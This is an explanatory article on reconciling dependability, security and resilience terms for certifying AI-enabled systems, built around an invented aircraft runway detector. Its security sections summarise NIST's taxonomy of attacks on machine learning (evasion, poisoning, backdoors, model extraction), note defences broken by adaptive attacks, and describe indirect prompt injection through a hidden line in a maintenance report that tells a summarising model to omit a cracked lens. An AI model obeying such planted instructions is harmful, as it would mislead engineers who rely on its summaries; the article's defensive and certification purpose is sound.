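# Reconciling dependability, resilience and cybersecurity vocabularies for the certification of AI-enabled systems

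## What has to be reconciled, and why certification needs it

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. The body reaches its finding largely by reading documents, so the finding can be no clearer than the words in them. When a system contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers set by training it on data instead of writing rules, those words come from three communities. Dependability engineers study how systems fail, security engineers study how people attack them, and resilience researchers study how they cope with disruption and change. The communities use many of the same words, including "robustness" and "integrity", but define them differently. Reconciling the vocabularies means agreeing on one meaning for each word and one word for each concept before the body certifies the system.

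### Three communities and their troubles

The field of dependability began in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when the builders of the first electronic computers had to work with unreliable components. They ran the same computation on two units and compared the results, or on three and took a vote. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, traces the field from there through the mathematicians who worked out how to build reliable logic from unreliable parts to the "fault-tolerant systems" of 1967, which could also detect a fault and recover from it. By 1980 specialists in different kinds of system and different kinds of failure needed a way to talk to each other, and two professional bodies set up a joint committee on terminology. Its work led to a synthesis in 1985, a book in five languages in 1992 and, in 2004, the version that engineers now use. That version,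 *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives its aim as "a minimum consensus on concepts within various specialties". Dacier recalls in *On the resilience of the dependability framework* that the framework started with a strong emphasis on accidents. Malicious faults were added to the classification only in the 1992 book.

Computer security began as a problem of shared machines. The American military had long protected classified data by putting the whole computer somewhere hard to get into. That stopped working once many people with different clearances could use one machine at the same time from distant terminals. In 1967 the Pentagon's research agency convened a task force on the problem. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), sorted the vulnerabilities into accidental disclosure, deliberate penetration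 and physical attack, and left physical attack out of scope. So from the start, a hardware failure that showed one user's data to another counted as a security problem, even if nobody intended it.

The security taxonomies grew out of the frustration of early analysts, who would break into a system, patch the flaw and then find another. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) describes two projects of the mid-1970s that looked for patterns in these flaws. One sorted operating-system flaws into seven categories. The other recorded more than 100 "errors" (the project's word for software flaws) from six operating systems, but its staff never published the database, and it no longer exists. Landwehr and colleagues then documented 50 flaws from the open literature and classified each by how and when it entered the system and where in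 the system it appeared. They hoped this would help people decide where to spend their effort.

The resilience community is less unified than the dependability and cybersecurity communities. Its best-known starting point is in ecology, where *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) contrasted engineered devices with natural systems. A device performs set tasks in a narrow range of predictable conditions, and its owner wants constant performance. A natural system keeps meeting unexpected conditions, so the interesting question is whether it persists at all. One of the paper's examples is a small crater lake in Italy, whose life stayed much the same while the surrounding land went from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC, the Romans built a road that slightly changed the drainage, and the whole lake altered.

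The idea of resilience has spread to many fields. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, finds it in public-health preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Laprie (2007), in *Resilience*, also found it in child psychology, industrial safety and business, and noted that people in computing had used "resilient" for more than thirty years, mostly to mean fault-tolerant. He thought the word would be more useful as a name for staying dependable through change, which engineers needed because computer networks had begun to grow, merge and take in new equipment while running. He also classified these changes by their nature, how foreseeable they are and how fast they come.

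Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that dependability and security had followed "distinct, but convergent paths". The two fields have partly converged, but in 2022 Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues still found limited overlaps between the communities' taxonomies in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*.

### What a certifier needs from a word

A taxonomy sorts the things in a field into named groups, often with smaller groups inside larger ones. Landwehr and colleagues warn that it is "not simply a neutral structure for categorizing specimens", because whoever draws it up decides which facts people will record and which differences will count. For example, someone who thinks problems come from wear will record a part's age, while someone who thinks they come from attackers will record who had access.

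A taxonomy can also be ambiguous. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* examines three older security taxonomies and shows that two flaws each fit more than one category in every one of them. Researchers can tolerate this ambiguity, but in certification it means that two competent assessors can read the same evidence and disagree about what the applicant has covered.

Suppose an applicant wants approval for a camera system that finds the runway while an aircraft lands. One requirement reads "the system shall tolerate interference", but nobody defines interference. The safety engineers take it to mean weather, glare and electrical noise, the security engineers take it to mean someone getting into the aircraft's networks, and each group tests only for its own meaning. Neither tests what happens if someone sets out rows of lamps in a field near the airport to look like runway lights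 from the air.

Neither the safety file nor the security file covers the lamps. The safety team left them to security because the act was deliberate. The security team left them to safety because nobody broke into anything and the light came in through the lens. Each team did everything that its own reading of the word required.

Ordinary scope statements can easily open a gap like this. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, lists "Cybersecurity is not addressed" among its limits, much as Ware had set physical attack aside. Both exclusions were sensible ways to keep a hard subject manageable, but if every study excludes the same topic, nobody covers it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes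 a related split between the dependability researchers and the machine-learning researchers who build monitors for learned components, and concludes that the risks are only partly covered.

The first step in closing the gap in the invented case would have been a definition of interference that includes the lamps, such as any light or signal from outside the aircraft that changes what the camera records, whoever or whatever sent it.

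The word also needs a test that two people with the same facts will answer in the same way. The answer can depend on the system, so a usable test has to specify the system and what people require of it. For example, Landwehr and colleagues ask whether letting users install their own programs is a security flaw. It plainly is in an air traffic control system, but forbidding it on a personal computer would be ridiculous.

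Certification also needs evidence, and "tolerates" gives a tester nothing to measure. Avižienis and colleagues hold that a specification must state how frequent and severe failures may be, for which classes of fault, and in which environment of use. Written that way, the requirement on interference would have obliged someone to list the sources of interference, and a reviewer could have asked why lamps were not on the list.

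Finally, a named person has to be responsible for the term. If one engineer had been responsible for "interference" in both files, that engineer would have considered who should deal with the lamps before the first landing took place.

### How a learned component gets its behaviour

Delseny and colleagues confine themselves to the form of machine learning that they consider a reasonable first step towards certification: supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Engineers collect examples, each made up of an input $x_i$ and the right answer $u_i$. For a runway detector the input is an image taken on approach, and the answer, or label, is an outline of the runway that a person or a program has drawn on it. The network is a function $h_\theta$ with a great many adjustable numbers $\theta$. Training adjusts those numbers, step by step, to make the average loss

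$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,u_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where $L$ measures how far the network's answer lies from the label. The engineers then freeze $\theta$ and test the network on labelled images that they kept out of the training.

The result will differ from the ideal function $f$, which gives the right answer for every image, for three reasons. The chosen design may have no setting of $\theta$ that matches $f$ exactly. The best setting for the images at hand may not be the best for all the images that could occur. And the adjustment procedure may stop before it reaches the best setting for the images at hand. These differences are inherent in the method and do not mean that anyone made a mistake. Machine-learning theory calls them approximation, estimation and optimisation "errors", and Delseny and colleagues warn that dependability uses the word differently.

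A certifier can check ordinary software against its specification and ask whether each instruction serves a requirement. A learned component that recognises runways can't be checked this way, because no one can write down what a runway looks like in every image from every approach. Dario and colleagues point out that this difficulty is usually why engineers turned to machine learning. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A certifier can hope to keep the second kind of failure rare in conventional software, but it is a constant concern with a learned component, because the training images serve as part of the specification and it is hard for a reviewer to notice that a kind of image is missing.

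Engineers can at least specify the conditions in which the component is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The idea came from automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for learned components in aircraft. For a runway detector, the ODD might give a range of distances and approach angles, the hours of daylight and a minimum visibility. These conditions describe the aircraft and its surroundings, but the network receives only pixels. An ODD can also set limits on image properties such as brightness or contrast, but Dario and colleagues caution that these limits do not always match those set on the operating conditions. Performance may drop outside the ODD, but whether that drop is dangerous is a separate question.

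The test result is reliable only if the images in use resemble those in the test, both in what they show and in how often each kind appears. Statisticians call this pattern of content and frequency a distribution, and a difference between the distributions in training and in use is a distribution shift. Dario and colleagues report two main types from the literature. In a covariate shift, the images show the same kinds of things but look different, for example because of the light or a new camera. In a semantic shift, the content itself changes, for example when a kind of object appears that was in no training image.

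The ODD and the training distribution are different things, though they should be close. Safety authorities recommend collecting training data that represents the ODD, but nothing guarantees that the data will represent it. If the ODD allows landings at dusk and all the training images were taken at midday, a dusk landing is inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, so it is permitted even though the test result has no bearing on it.

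### The runway detector and five ways to mislead it

The camera system in the invented case can illustrate more than one argument, so its parts are described here. A camera in the nose of the aircraft photographs the view ahead several times a second. A neural network takes each image and returns the positions of the runway's four corners. A conventional program uses the corners to calculate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the approach path and how far above or below it, and the autopilot steers by these two numbers. The crew can take over at any time, provided they notice that something is wrong. Although this design is invented, Dario and colleagues use the same task, runway detection, in their experiment on monitors.

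Fog can reduce the contrast between tarmac and grass so much that the network puts the runway's corners in the wrong place or fails to find them. Errors can also enter earlier, during training. If annotators often outline the taxiway beside the runway by mistake, the network will learn to mark taxiways. An attacker with access to the training data can draw the same wrong outlines on purpose, and one without any access can put deceptive lights on the ground. After certification, the airport may also repaint its runway with markings that appear in none of the training images.

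All five cases can produce the same four wrong corners, and an investigator who had only the network's output could not tell which had happened. The bad label and the tampered label may even be identical, pixel for pixel. The difference still matters because the remedies differ. Landwehr and colleagues observe that more review and testing should reduce the flaws people introduce by accident, but are much less likely to help against planted flaws, for which hiring trustworthy people and testing by attacking the system may work better. Fog and lamps both reach the detector through the lens, but the lamps have an owner who can move them after learning what the detector ignores. The repainted runway fits neither of the older communities well, because no part broke and nobody attacked the system; its environment changed, much as it did for Holling's lake.

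An engineer who has to certify such a detector is best off starting with the source taxonomies, each in its own terms, because nobody can spot a clash between two vocabularies while knowing only one of them. The engineer can then list the clashes and find out which definitions regulators and standards bodies have already fixed, since an applicant cannot renegotiate those. The next step is to choose a structure for the shared vocabulary, within the limits those definitions set. The five troubles are a fair test of that structure, as each should have one place in it and an owner. The last step is to turn the terms into measurable claims.

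## Describing a failure in dependability terms

The dependability taxonomy is a good place to start because it describes accidents and attacks in the same terms. It took more than twenty years to develop. As Avižienis and colleagues recount, the joint committee's work led to seven position papers in 1982, and the 1992 book added security as an attribute of dependable systems. In 1995, Laprie began to treat security as a composite of several attributes and included faults that people introduce deliberately but without malice. The 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr expanded the classification of faults and added competence. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie later called the terminology widely accepted, citing conferences that had changed "fault-tolerant" in their names to "dependable".

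### System, function and service

Avižienis and colleagues define a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, such as machines, programs, people and the physical world, which together form its environment. A system consists of components, each of which is also a system, so the same definitions apply at every level until an engineer sees no point in looking further inside. The runway detector can be a component of the aircraft in one analysis and a system of three components in another: the camera, the network and the position program.

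A system's function is what people intend it to do, and the functional specification describes that function. The service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A user is another system that receives the service, so the network's user is the position program, not the pilot. The position program receives the four corners of the runway, which belong to the network's external state. The intermediate values from which the network computes those corners belong to its internal state, which no user perceives.

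Service is correct when it implements the system's function. A failure is the event in which delivered service departs from correct service, so an investigator can give it a time. The outage that follows lasts until correct service resumes. If glare causes the network to output wrong corners for three images in a row, the network fails once, at the first image, and the outage lasts for three images.

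Failures can differ in their content and timing, whether the system signals them, whether all users perceive them alike, and how much harm they do. Wrong runway corners are a content failure, while correct corners that arrive too late are a timing failure. If the detector reports "no runway found", the failure is signalled and the crew can act on it. Wrong corners with no warning are an unsignalled failure, which is probably far more dangerous. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service.

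### The chain from fault to failure

An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Many errors never do. The system may have redundancy, intentional or not, that corrects the wrong value, or it may overwrite the value before anything uses it.

A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The definition needs the word "adjudged" because every cause has a cause of its own. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis et al.) notes that one could keep asking why programmers make mistakes or why circuits break, and describes "fault" as the concept that stops this regress. Different people stop at different causes. A repair shop may be satisfied to know that a chip is broken, while a semiconductor physicist will want to know why it broke.

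Failure statistics can change depending on where an analysis stops tracing causes. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of slides by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell for a 2004 congress, estimates the share of failures due to each kind of non-malicious fault. For large controlled systems, such as commercial airliners and telephone networks, it attributes 40–50% to people interacting with the system and 15–20% to development. It adds that closer analysis often traces the interaction faults back to development. The same accident can therefore be attributed to the pilot or the designer. A certification file needs a rule for where to stop, and a sensible one is to trace causes back at least as far as something that the applicant or a supplier could have changed.

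A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant when it does not. The input that makes a dormant fault active is called its activation pattern. A fault is solid if engineers can systematically reproduce its activation, and elusive if they cannot. A network with frozen parameters and deterministic arithmetic gives the same wrong corners whenever it processes the same image, so its faults should be solid. In practice, they will look elusive unless someone saved the image that activated them.

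An error spreads through a component by ordinary computation, and the component fails when the error reaches its users. That failure is then an external fault for whichever component receives the service:

$$\text{fault} \xrightarrow{\text{activation}} \text{error} \xrightarrow{\text{propagation}} \text{failure} \xrightarrow{\text{causation}} \text{fault} \rightarrow \cdots$$

An external fault can usually do harm only if the system has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that makes the harm possible. Some standards order the terms "fault" and "error" differently. For example, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error.

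### From a wrong outline to a wrong turn

In one example from *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a programmer's mistake leaves a faulty instruction in the software, where it lies dormant until an input triggers it. The mislabelled training image follows the same pattern, with training as an extra stage.

An annotator mistakes a taxiway for the runway and outlines it. The annotator's service is to supply correct outlines, so this is the annotator's failure, and it leaves a fault in the training data. The fault stays dormant until the training program uses the image and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ slightly in the wrong direction. One such outline among many thousands will probably make no detectable difference. If there are many similar ones, the finished network may mark taxiways as runways. Training has then failed to deliver a network that finds runways, and the frozen $\theta$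 contains a fault.

This fault can stay dormant through every test and years of landings at airports where the taxiway lies well away from the runway. Its activation pattern is an image with a taxiway close beside the runway, in similar light and from a similar angle to the mislabelled images. When the camera records such an image, the network's intermediate values go wrong, which is an error. The network fails when it returns the corners of the taxiway. These corners are an external fault for the position program, which calculates from them that the aircraft is too far to one side. The autopilot receives this result and steers towards the taxiway.

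The chain can break at several points. The position program could compare the width of the supposed runway with the width on the airport chart and reject a taxiway as too narrow. The next image may give correct corners before the aircraft has moved much, or the crew may notice and take over.

Avižienis and colleagues define the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's, and they define trust as accepted dependence. The less A can tolerate B's failures, the more its designers have trusted B, perhaps without thinking about it. Designers who give the position program no check on the corners have trusted the network completely, regardless of what is written in the safety file.

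### When the specification is at fault

The definition of failure refers to the function, not the specification, so a system can meet its specification and still fail. Suppose the specification requires the corners of "the runway" to within a few pixels, and the detector passes every test. At an airport with two parallel runways, it then accurately returns the corners of the wrong one, where another aircraft is waiting to take off. The detector has met the requirement as written but has not delivered correct service.

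Avižienis and colleagues call the cause a specification fault. It may be an omission, as in this case, or something wrong in the text, such as an unwarranted assumption, an inconsistency or a typing mistake. They point out that people may recognise the failure only from its consequences, and they accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

If a failure can be disputed, someone has to decide whether it occurred. Randell (2008) considers it normally impracticable to list all of a system's possible failures beforehand, and he appeals instead to a "judgemental system". In a mailing-list message quoted in Morgan's *Program Specification* (2020), he distinguishes the system, its environment, and a further system that decides whether a failure has occurred. Two judges may disagree, one judge may decide differently at different times, and one judge may find that another has failed.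 In aviation, the certification body might judge a detector acceptable and the accident investigators might later judge otherwise. Randell's account provides no way to choose between them, so a certification vocabulary has to specify who judges as well as what counts as a failure.

The dependability and security specification, which sets the goals for each attribute, can itself contain faults, such as the omission of the lamps from the requirement on "interference". Avižienis and colleagues warn that a specification can also be too demanding. The requirements for a planned replacement of the American air traffic control system at first limited complete outages to 3 seconds a year, and a new contract in 1994 relaxed the limit to 5 minutes. The project failed in development and wasted $1.5 billion, which they blame on organisational incompetence as well as the overly strict requirement.

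### What dependability and security consist of

The 2004 paper gives two definitions of dependability. The original one is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. It is broad, but provides no criterion for deciding whether a system that sometimes fails, as nearly all do, is still dependable. The alternative definition adds one by requiring a dependable system to keep the frequency and severity of its service failures within acceptable limits. A system that exceeds either limit suffers a dependability failure.

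A certifier should quote the alternative definition with care, because the paper has "more frequent *and* more severe" in one place and "or" in another. With "and", a detector that caused an aircraft to crash could still meet the definition if such failures were rare. The paper's definition of a dependability failure and the authors' later slides both use "or", so they surely meant "or".

Dependability has five attributes, and security brings in confidentiality as a sixth.

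| Attribute | Definition | A question about the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | Does it find the runway when the approach begins? |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Does it keep finding it until touchdown? |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | Can a failure lead to a crash? |
| Integrity | Absence of improper system alterations | Is $\theta$ the version that the engineers tested? |
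| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Can engineers retrain it after an airport repaints its runway? |
| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure of information | Could a stranger obtain $\theta$? |

These attributes can conflict. A detector that withdraws its answer at the slightest doubt may be very safe, but it will often be unavailable.

The table omits security because Avižienis and colleagues treat it as a composite. A secure system has confidentiality, integrity and availability at the same time, with availability for authorised actions only. Avižienis and colleagues also define security as the absence of unauthorised access to, or handling of, system state.

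Integrity has a different meaning within this composite. In dependability, it is the absence of any *improper* alteration, including damage to hardware and anything that blocks a correct update. In security, "improper" means "unauthorised". If a technician authorised to service the aircraft loads last year's $\theta$ by mistake, the detector loses its integrity in the dependability sense but keeps it in the security sense, because nobody exceeded their authority. If an attacker loads the same file, the detector loses its integrity in both senses. The statement "the integrity of the parameters is assured" in a certification file could therefore be true for the security team and false for the safety team.

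Versions of the taxonomy also differ on confidentiality. The report that preceded the 2004 paper lists it as an attribute of dependability, as do Laprie's later slides, but the 2004 paper introduces it only with security. An applicant who cites the taxonomy therefore has to specify the version.

### Eight viewpoints on a fault

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" (2004) classifies faults from eight viewpoints, each with two classes. The table applies them to two faults from the paper, a flaw and an exploit. The flaw is code that copies input into memory without checking that it fits. The exploit is a script that uses the flaw to get into the system.

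| Viewpoint | Classes | The flaw | The exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | Development or operational | Development | Operational |
| System boundaries | Internal or external | Internal | External |
| Phenomenological cause | Natural or human-made | Human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software | Software |
| Objective | Malicious or non-malicious | Non-malicious | Malicious |
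| Intent | Deliberate or non-deliberate | Non-deliberate | Does not apply |
| Capability | Accidental or due to incompetence | Either | Does not apply |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent | Either |

The table shows two faults, caused by different people, in what everyday speech might call "a security problem". A programmer left the flaw during development and meant no harm. An attacker ran the exploit during use, and it worked only because the flaw was already there. The developer can repair the flaw, and the operator may be able to block the exploit in the meantime. Avižienis and colleagues see a close parallel in physical faults, where radiation "exploits" a lack of shielding.

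The intent viewpoint separates mistakes, which people make unknowingly, from bad decisions, which they make knowingly without realising that the result is a fault. For example, a team that skips a second check of the outlines to save money has made a bad decision. The capability viewpoint concerns whether the person, or the whole organisation, was competent to do the job. A board of inquiry or a court may have to decide that.

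The capability criterion was new in 2004. The earlier report had only six criteria, and one of them, also called "intent", separated deliberately malicious faults from all others. The 2004 paper replaced it with objective, intent and capability. The meanings of these terms have changed slightly since then. ReSIST, a European research project, turned the paper into a formal catalogue of terms, and *(Re-)presentation of the ReSIST ontology in FL* (Martin, 2008) published that catalogue with corrections. In the catalogue, a deliberate fault comes from a conscious decision, with or without malice, whereas the 2004 paper does not apply intent to malicious faults.

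Eight viewpoints with two classes each give $2^8 = 256$ combinations, of which 31 have been identified as likely, though more may be identified in the future. Natural faults show why the number falls so far. They account for 128 of the combinations, but nature has no objective, intent or competence, which removes three viewpoints, and natural faults affect only hardware, which removes a fourth. Only five classes of natural fault remain. Production defects make up one, and natural faults during use make up four, because they can be internal or external and permanent or transient. Malicious faults supply another six classes, and non-malicious human-made faults supply the other 20.

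The 31 fault classes fall into three groups. Development faults arise while people build or modify the system (11 classes), physical faults affect hardware (18), and interaction faults originate outside the system during use (18). These numbers add up to more than 31 because 16 classes belong to two groups. For example, a cosmic ray that upsets a chip in flight is both a physical fault and an interaction fault. The groups are therefore a poor basis for dividing work between teams unless someone decides who takes the shared classes.

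The wrong outline is a development fault. It is human-made, in software (which includes data), non-malicious, non-deliberate and permanent until someone corrects it. If an attacker drew the outline, its objective is malicious, and the classifications by intent and capability no longer apply.

### Four ways to deal with faults

Avižienis and colleagues group methods for achieving dependability and security under four headings. Fault prevention keeps faults from arising, for example by giving annotators clear instructions on what counts as a runway. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of the faults that do arise. It consists of verification, diagnosis and correction, then verification again in case the correction introduced new faults. For the detector, engineers might find that the network marks taxiways as runways, trace this to the outlines, correct them, retrain the network and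 rerun all the old tests.

Fault tolerance avoids failures when faults are present by detecting errors and recovering from them. To recover, the system can return to a saved state, move to a new state that is free of the detected errors, or use redundant information to correct the error. The 2004 paper still lists "resilience" as a synonym for fault tolerance. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults are present, how many will occur and their likely consequences.

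The four headings match the original definition of dependability fairly well. Fault prevention and tolerance enable a system to deliver a service that people can trust, while fault removal and forecasting provide the justification for trusting it, which is what a certifier mostly depends on.

Running one computation on several channels is a common method of fault tolerance. Identical channels are enough against hardware faults if the hardware in each channel fails independently. They don't protect against a solid development fault, because every channel contains it. Two copies of the network would mark the same taxiway, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. The recommended method for such faults is design diversity, in which separate teams build channels with the same function. Separate designs may not be enough for learned components, because two different networks trained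 on the same wrong outlines could make the same mistake. The training data would have to be separate as well.

The taxonomy also defines coverage, which measures how well the situations in an analysis represent those the system will meet in use. For a learned component, this is close to the question of distribution shift, although the taxonomy applies the term to tests and assumptions about faults. According to the taxonomy, checking coverage precisely would take far more knowledge of the technology and its future use than anyone generally has.

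### Where the authors stop

By its own account, the 2004 paper gives confidentiality less attention than it deserves, for lack of space. An engineer worried that someone might steal $\theta$, or recover the training images from it, will find a definition of confidentiality there but little help with protecting it.

The larger gap concerns measurement. The alternative definition of dependability needs numbers for the frequency and severity of failures, but Avižienis and colleagues saw no consensus on how to measure dependability and security. They reported that specialists considered evaluation unfeasible or its results not significant for some purposes, because a probabilistic basis was missing or not widely accepted. Their examples were safety with respect to accidental development faults and security with respect to intentional faults. The runway detector is exposed to both kinds of fault.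 Their congress slides end with a list of open topics that includes unified measures for malicious and non-malicious faults.

According to the 2004 paper, assessors have worked around the gap in two ways. They examine how carefully the developers worked and sometimes grade the system on that. In aerospace, the specification may also state how many faults a system must tolerate. For example, "fail-operational, fail-safe" means that the system keeps working after one fault and fails harmlessly after a second. This method suits equipment whose parts break one at a time. It is much harder to apply to a neural network, because the effect of a wrong outline is spread across $\theta$ and there is no agreed way to count the resulting faults.

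## Describing an attack in security terms

Security engineers usually begin an analysis with something worth protecting, which they call an asset. One asset of the runway detector is its trained parameters $\theta$, which were expensive to produce. A competitor who wants a copy is a threat actor, meaning a person or group with a reason to harm the asset and some means of doing it. If technicians load $\theta$ into the aircraft from a laptop that stores the file unencrypted, the unencrypted file is a vulnerability. If the competitor bribes someone to borrow the laptop and copy the file, that is the attack, and the loss of a commercial secret is its impact. Encrypting the file would be a control, a measure that makes the attack harder or the impact smaller. Flammini and colleagues sort cybersecurity into process, technology and people, so controls also include non-technical measures, such as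 a rule against leaving the laptop unattended and the training that explains the rule.

The analysis ends with an estimate of risk. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the American standards institute NIST, defines risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. It does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

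An attack that exploits a vulnerability causes an intrusion. Dacier takes his definition from MAFTIA, a European project on fault tolerance for internet applications, which describes an intrusion as a malicious fault in the software domain that originates outside the system during use. An attack on a system without the vulnerability does not cause an intrusion. Dacier considers this the most frequent case, as people launch millions of attacks against well-protected machines. An attack can also fail when the vulnerability is present, because the attacker is incompetent or because the attack depends on timing that goes wrong.

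The vulnerability corresponds to the flaw in the dependability taxonomy and the attack to the exploit, while the impact is the harm a failure causes. The asset and the threat actor have no real counterpart in the dependability chain, apart from the label "malicious" on a fault.

### An opponent who chooses

Unlike fog, an attacker deliberately looks for the conditions the detector handles worst. Suppose the network misreads a certain pattern of lights that appears by chance on one approach in ten million. As an accident, this might be rare enough to accept. But someone who discovers the pattern can lay it out under the approach path on an evening of their choice, so the one-in-ten-million figure doesn't measure the risk of an attack.

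The difference can be written down. A test on ordinary images estimates the average loss, on the left below. An attacker who can alter the image cares about the quantity on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(h_\theta(x),u)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(h_\theta(x+\delta),u)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the image and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. If the attacker also chooses the day, the outer average becomes a maximum. The left-hand quantity can be tiny while the right-hand one is large. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two, in which training that protects a network against attack usually reduces its accuracy on clean data. Specifying $\Delta$ is also hard. Much of the research takes it to be every change below a certain size, but a row of lamps is not a small change in that sense.

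An opponent also adapts to the defender's actions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have often tested a new defence against weak attacks, and others have then broken it with stronger ones. One team bypassed 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples, and another circumvented 13 defences by adapting its attacks to them. Researchers who propose a defence are advised to try to break it themselves. Some defences come with a proof. Randomised smoothing, which takes a classifier's most likely answer when random noise is added to the input, guarantees that this answer will stay the same if the input changes by less than a certain amount, but the guarantee typically covers only some inputs.

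These attacks do not require a sophisticated attacker. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping and blurring rather than the optimisation methods common in the research literature. A face-recognition service counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, with methods including masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

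### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy dates from March 2025. NIST's page lists no successor, and the OECD's catalogue entry for the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), still describes the March 2025 edition after an update in May 2026. That edition added an index with a code for each attack, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Vassilev, presenting the changes, said that one purpose of the index was to allow fine-grained references. Such references could be useful in a certification file.

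Clean-label poisoning has a single code although it appears under two goals, while model poisoning has three codes, so an applicant should cite the goal along with the code. NIST's page (Vassilev et al.) also has a June 2025 note about an error on page x, where the index begins.

The taxonomy separates predictive systems, such as the runway detector, from generative systems, which produce text or images. It classifies attacks on each by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers of predictive systems aim to break availability, integrity or privacy. "Privacy" here includes the secrecy of $\theta$, which is called confidentiality in traditional cybersecurity.

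| Attack | Stage | Goal | What the attacker needs | A case for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Control of the input, or queries | Lamps that look like a runway |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Availability | Control of some training data | So many bad outlines that the network is useless |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Integrity | Control of some training data | Wrong outlines for one airport only |
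| Backdoor poisoning | Both | Integrity | Control of training data and input | Wrong corners whenever a certain sign is in view |
| Energy-latency | Deployment | Availability | Queries | Images that delay the answer |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy | Queries | Finding out whether a given image was in the training set |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Queries | Building a working copy of the network |

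An attacker may also be able to control the model or its source code. NIST's list of capabilities also includes "label limit", although this is a restriction. It describes attackers who can add images to the training set but cannot choose the labels, because honest annotators draw the outlines. These attackers can still do damage by choosing the images carefully. This is the clean-label poisoning mentioned above, which a second check of the outlines would not catch.

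The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. White-box attacks assume that the attacker knows a great deal, and engineers study them mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. An applicant who tests only against black-box attackers is relying on $\theta$ staying secret, so keeping the laptop secure matters for more than commercial reasons. Vassilev and colleagues observe that model extraction is often a step towards a stronger attack.

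Keeping a model's internals secret may offer little protection. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Attackers who cannot query the target can train a substitute network, design adversarial examples against it, and try them on the target. Such examples often transfer, perhaps because different networks learn similar boundaries between classes.

Generative systems face most of the same attacks and some new ones. The best known is prompt injection, in which an attacker overrides the instructions a developer has given a language model. In a direct attack, the attacker types the prompt. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants text in a document or web page that the model will later read for somebody else. Suppose an airline uses a language model to summarise maintenance reports, and a supplier's report contains a hidden line telling the model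 to leave out any mention of a cracked lens. The engineer who reads the summary is the victim and has typed nothing unusual. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, much like the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. They suggest that designers may assume injection will happen and limit what the model can do, because current defences do not give full protection.

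For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting the system to produce something its owner has forbidden. It also adds an attacker capability, control of outside resources such as that supplier's report.

Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave attacks on the surrounding computers to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies and exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Their taxonomy therefore does not cover fog or an annotator's honest mistake.

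### Catalogues of techniques and of flaws

Classifying an attack by goal and capability gives only its type. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base that began in 2020, adds the steps an attacker takes. It groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at each step, and links them to mitigations and case studies. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, published research or a documented incident supports every technique. An engineer can use ATLAS to check whether a threat analysis has skipped a step. For example, the analysis might start with the lamps already in the field and omit how the attacker chose the pattern.

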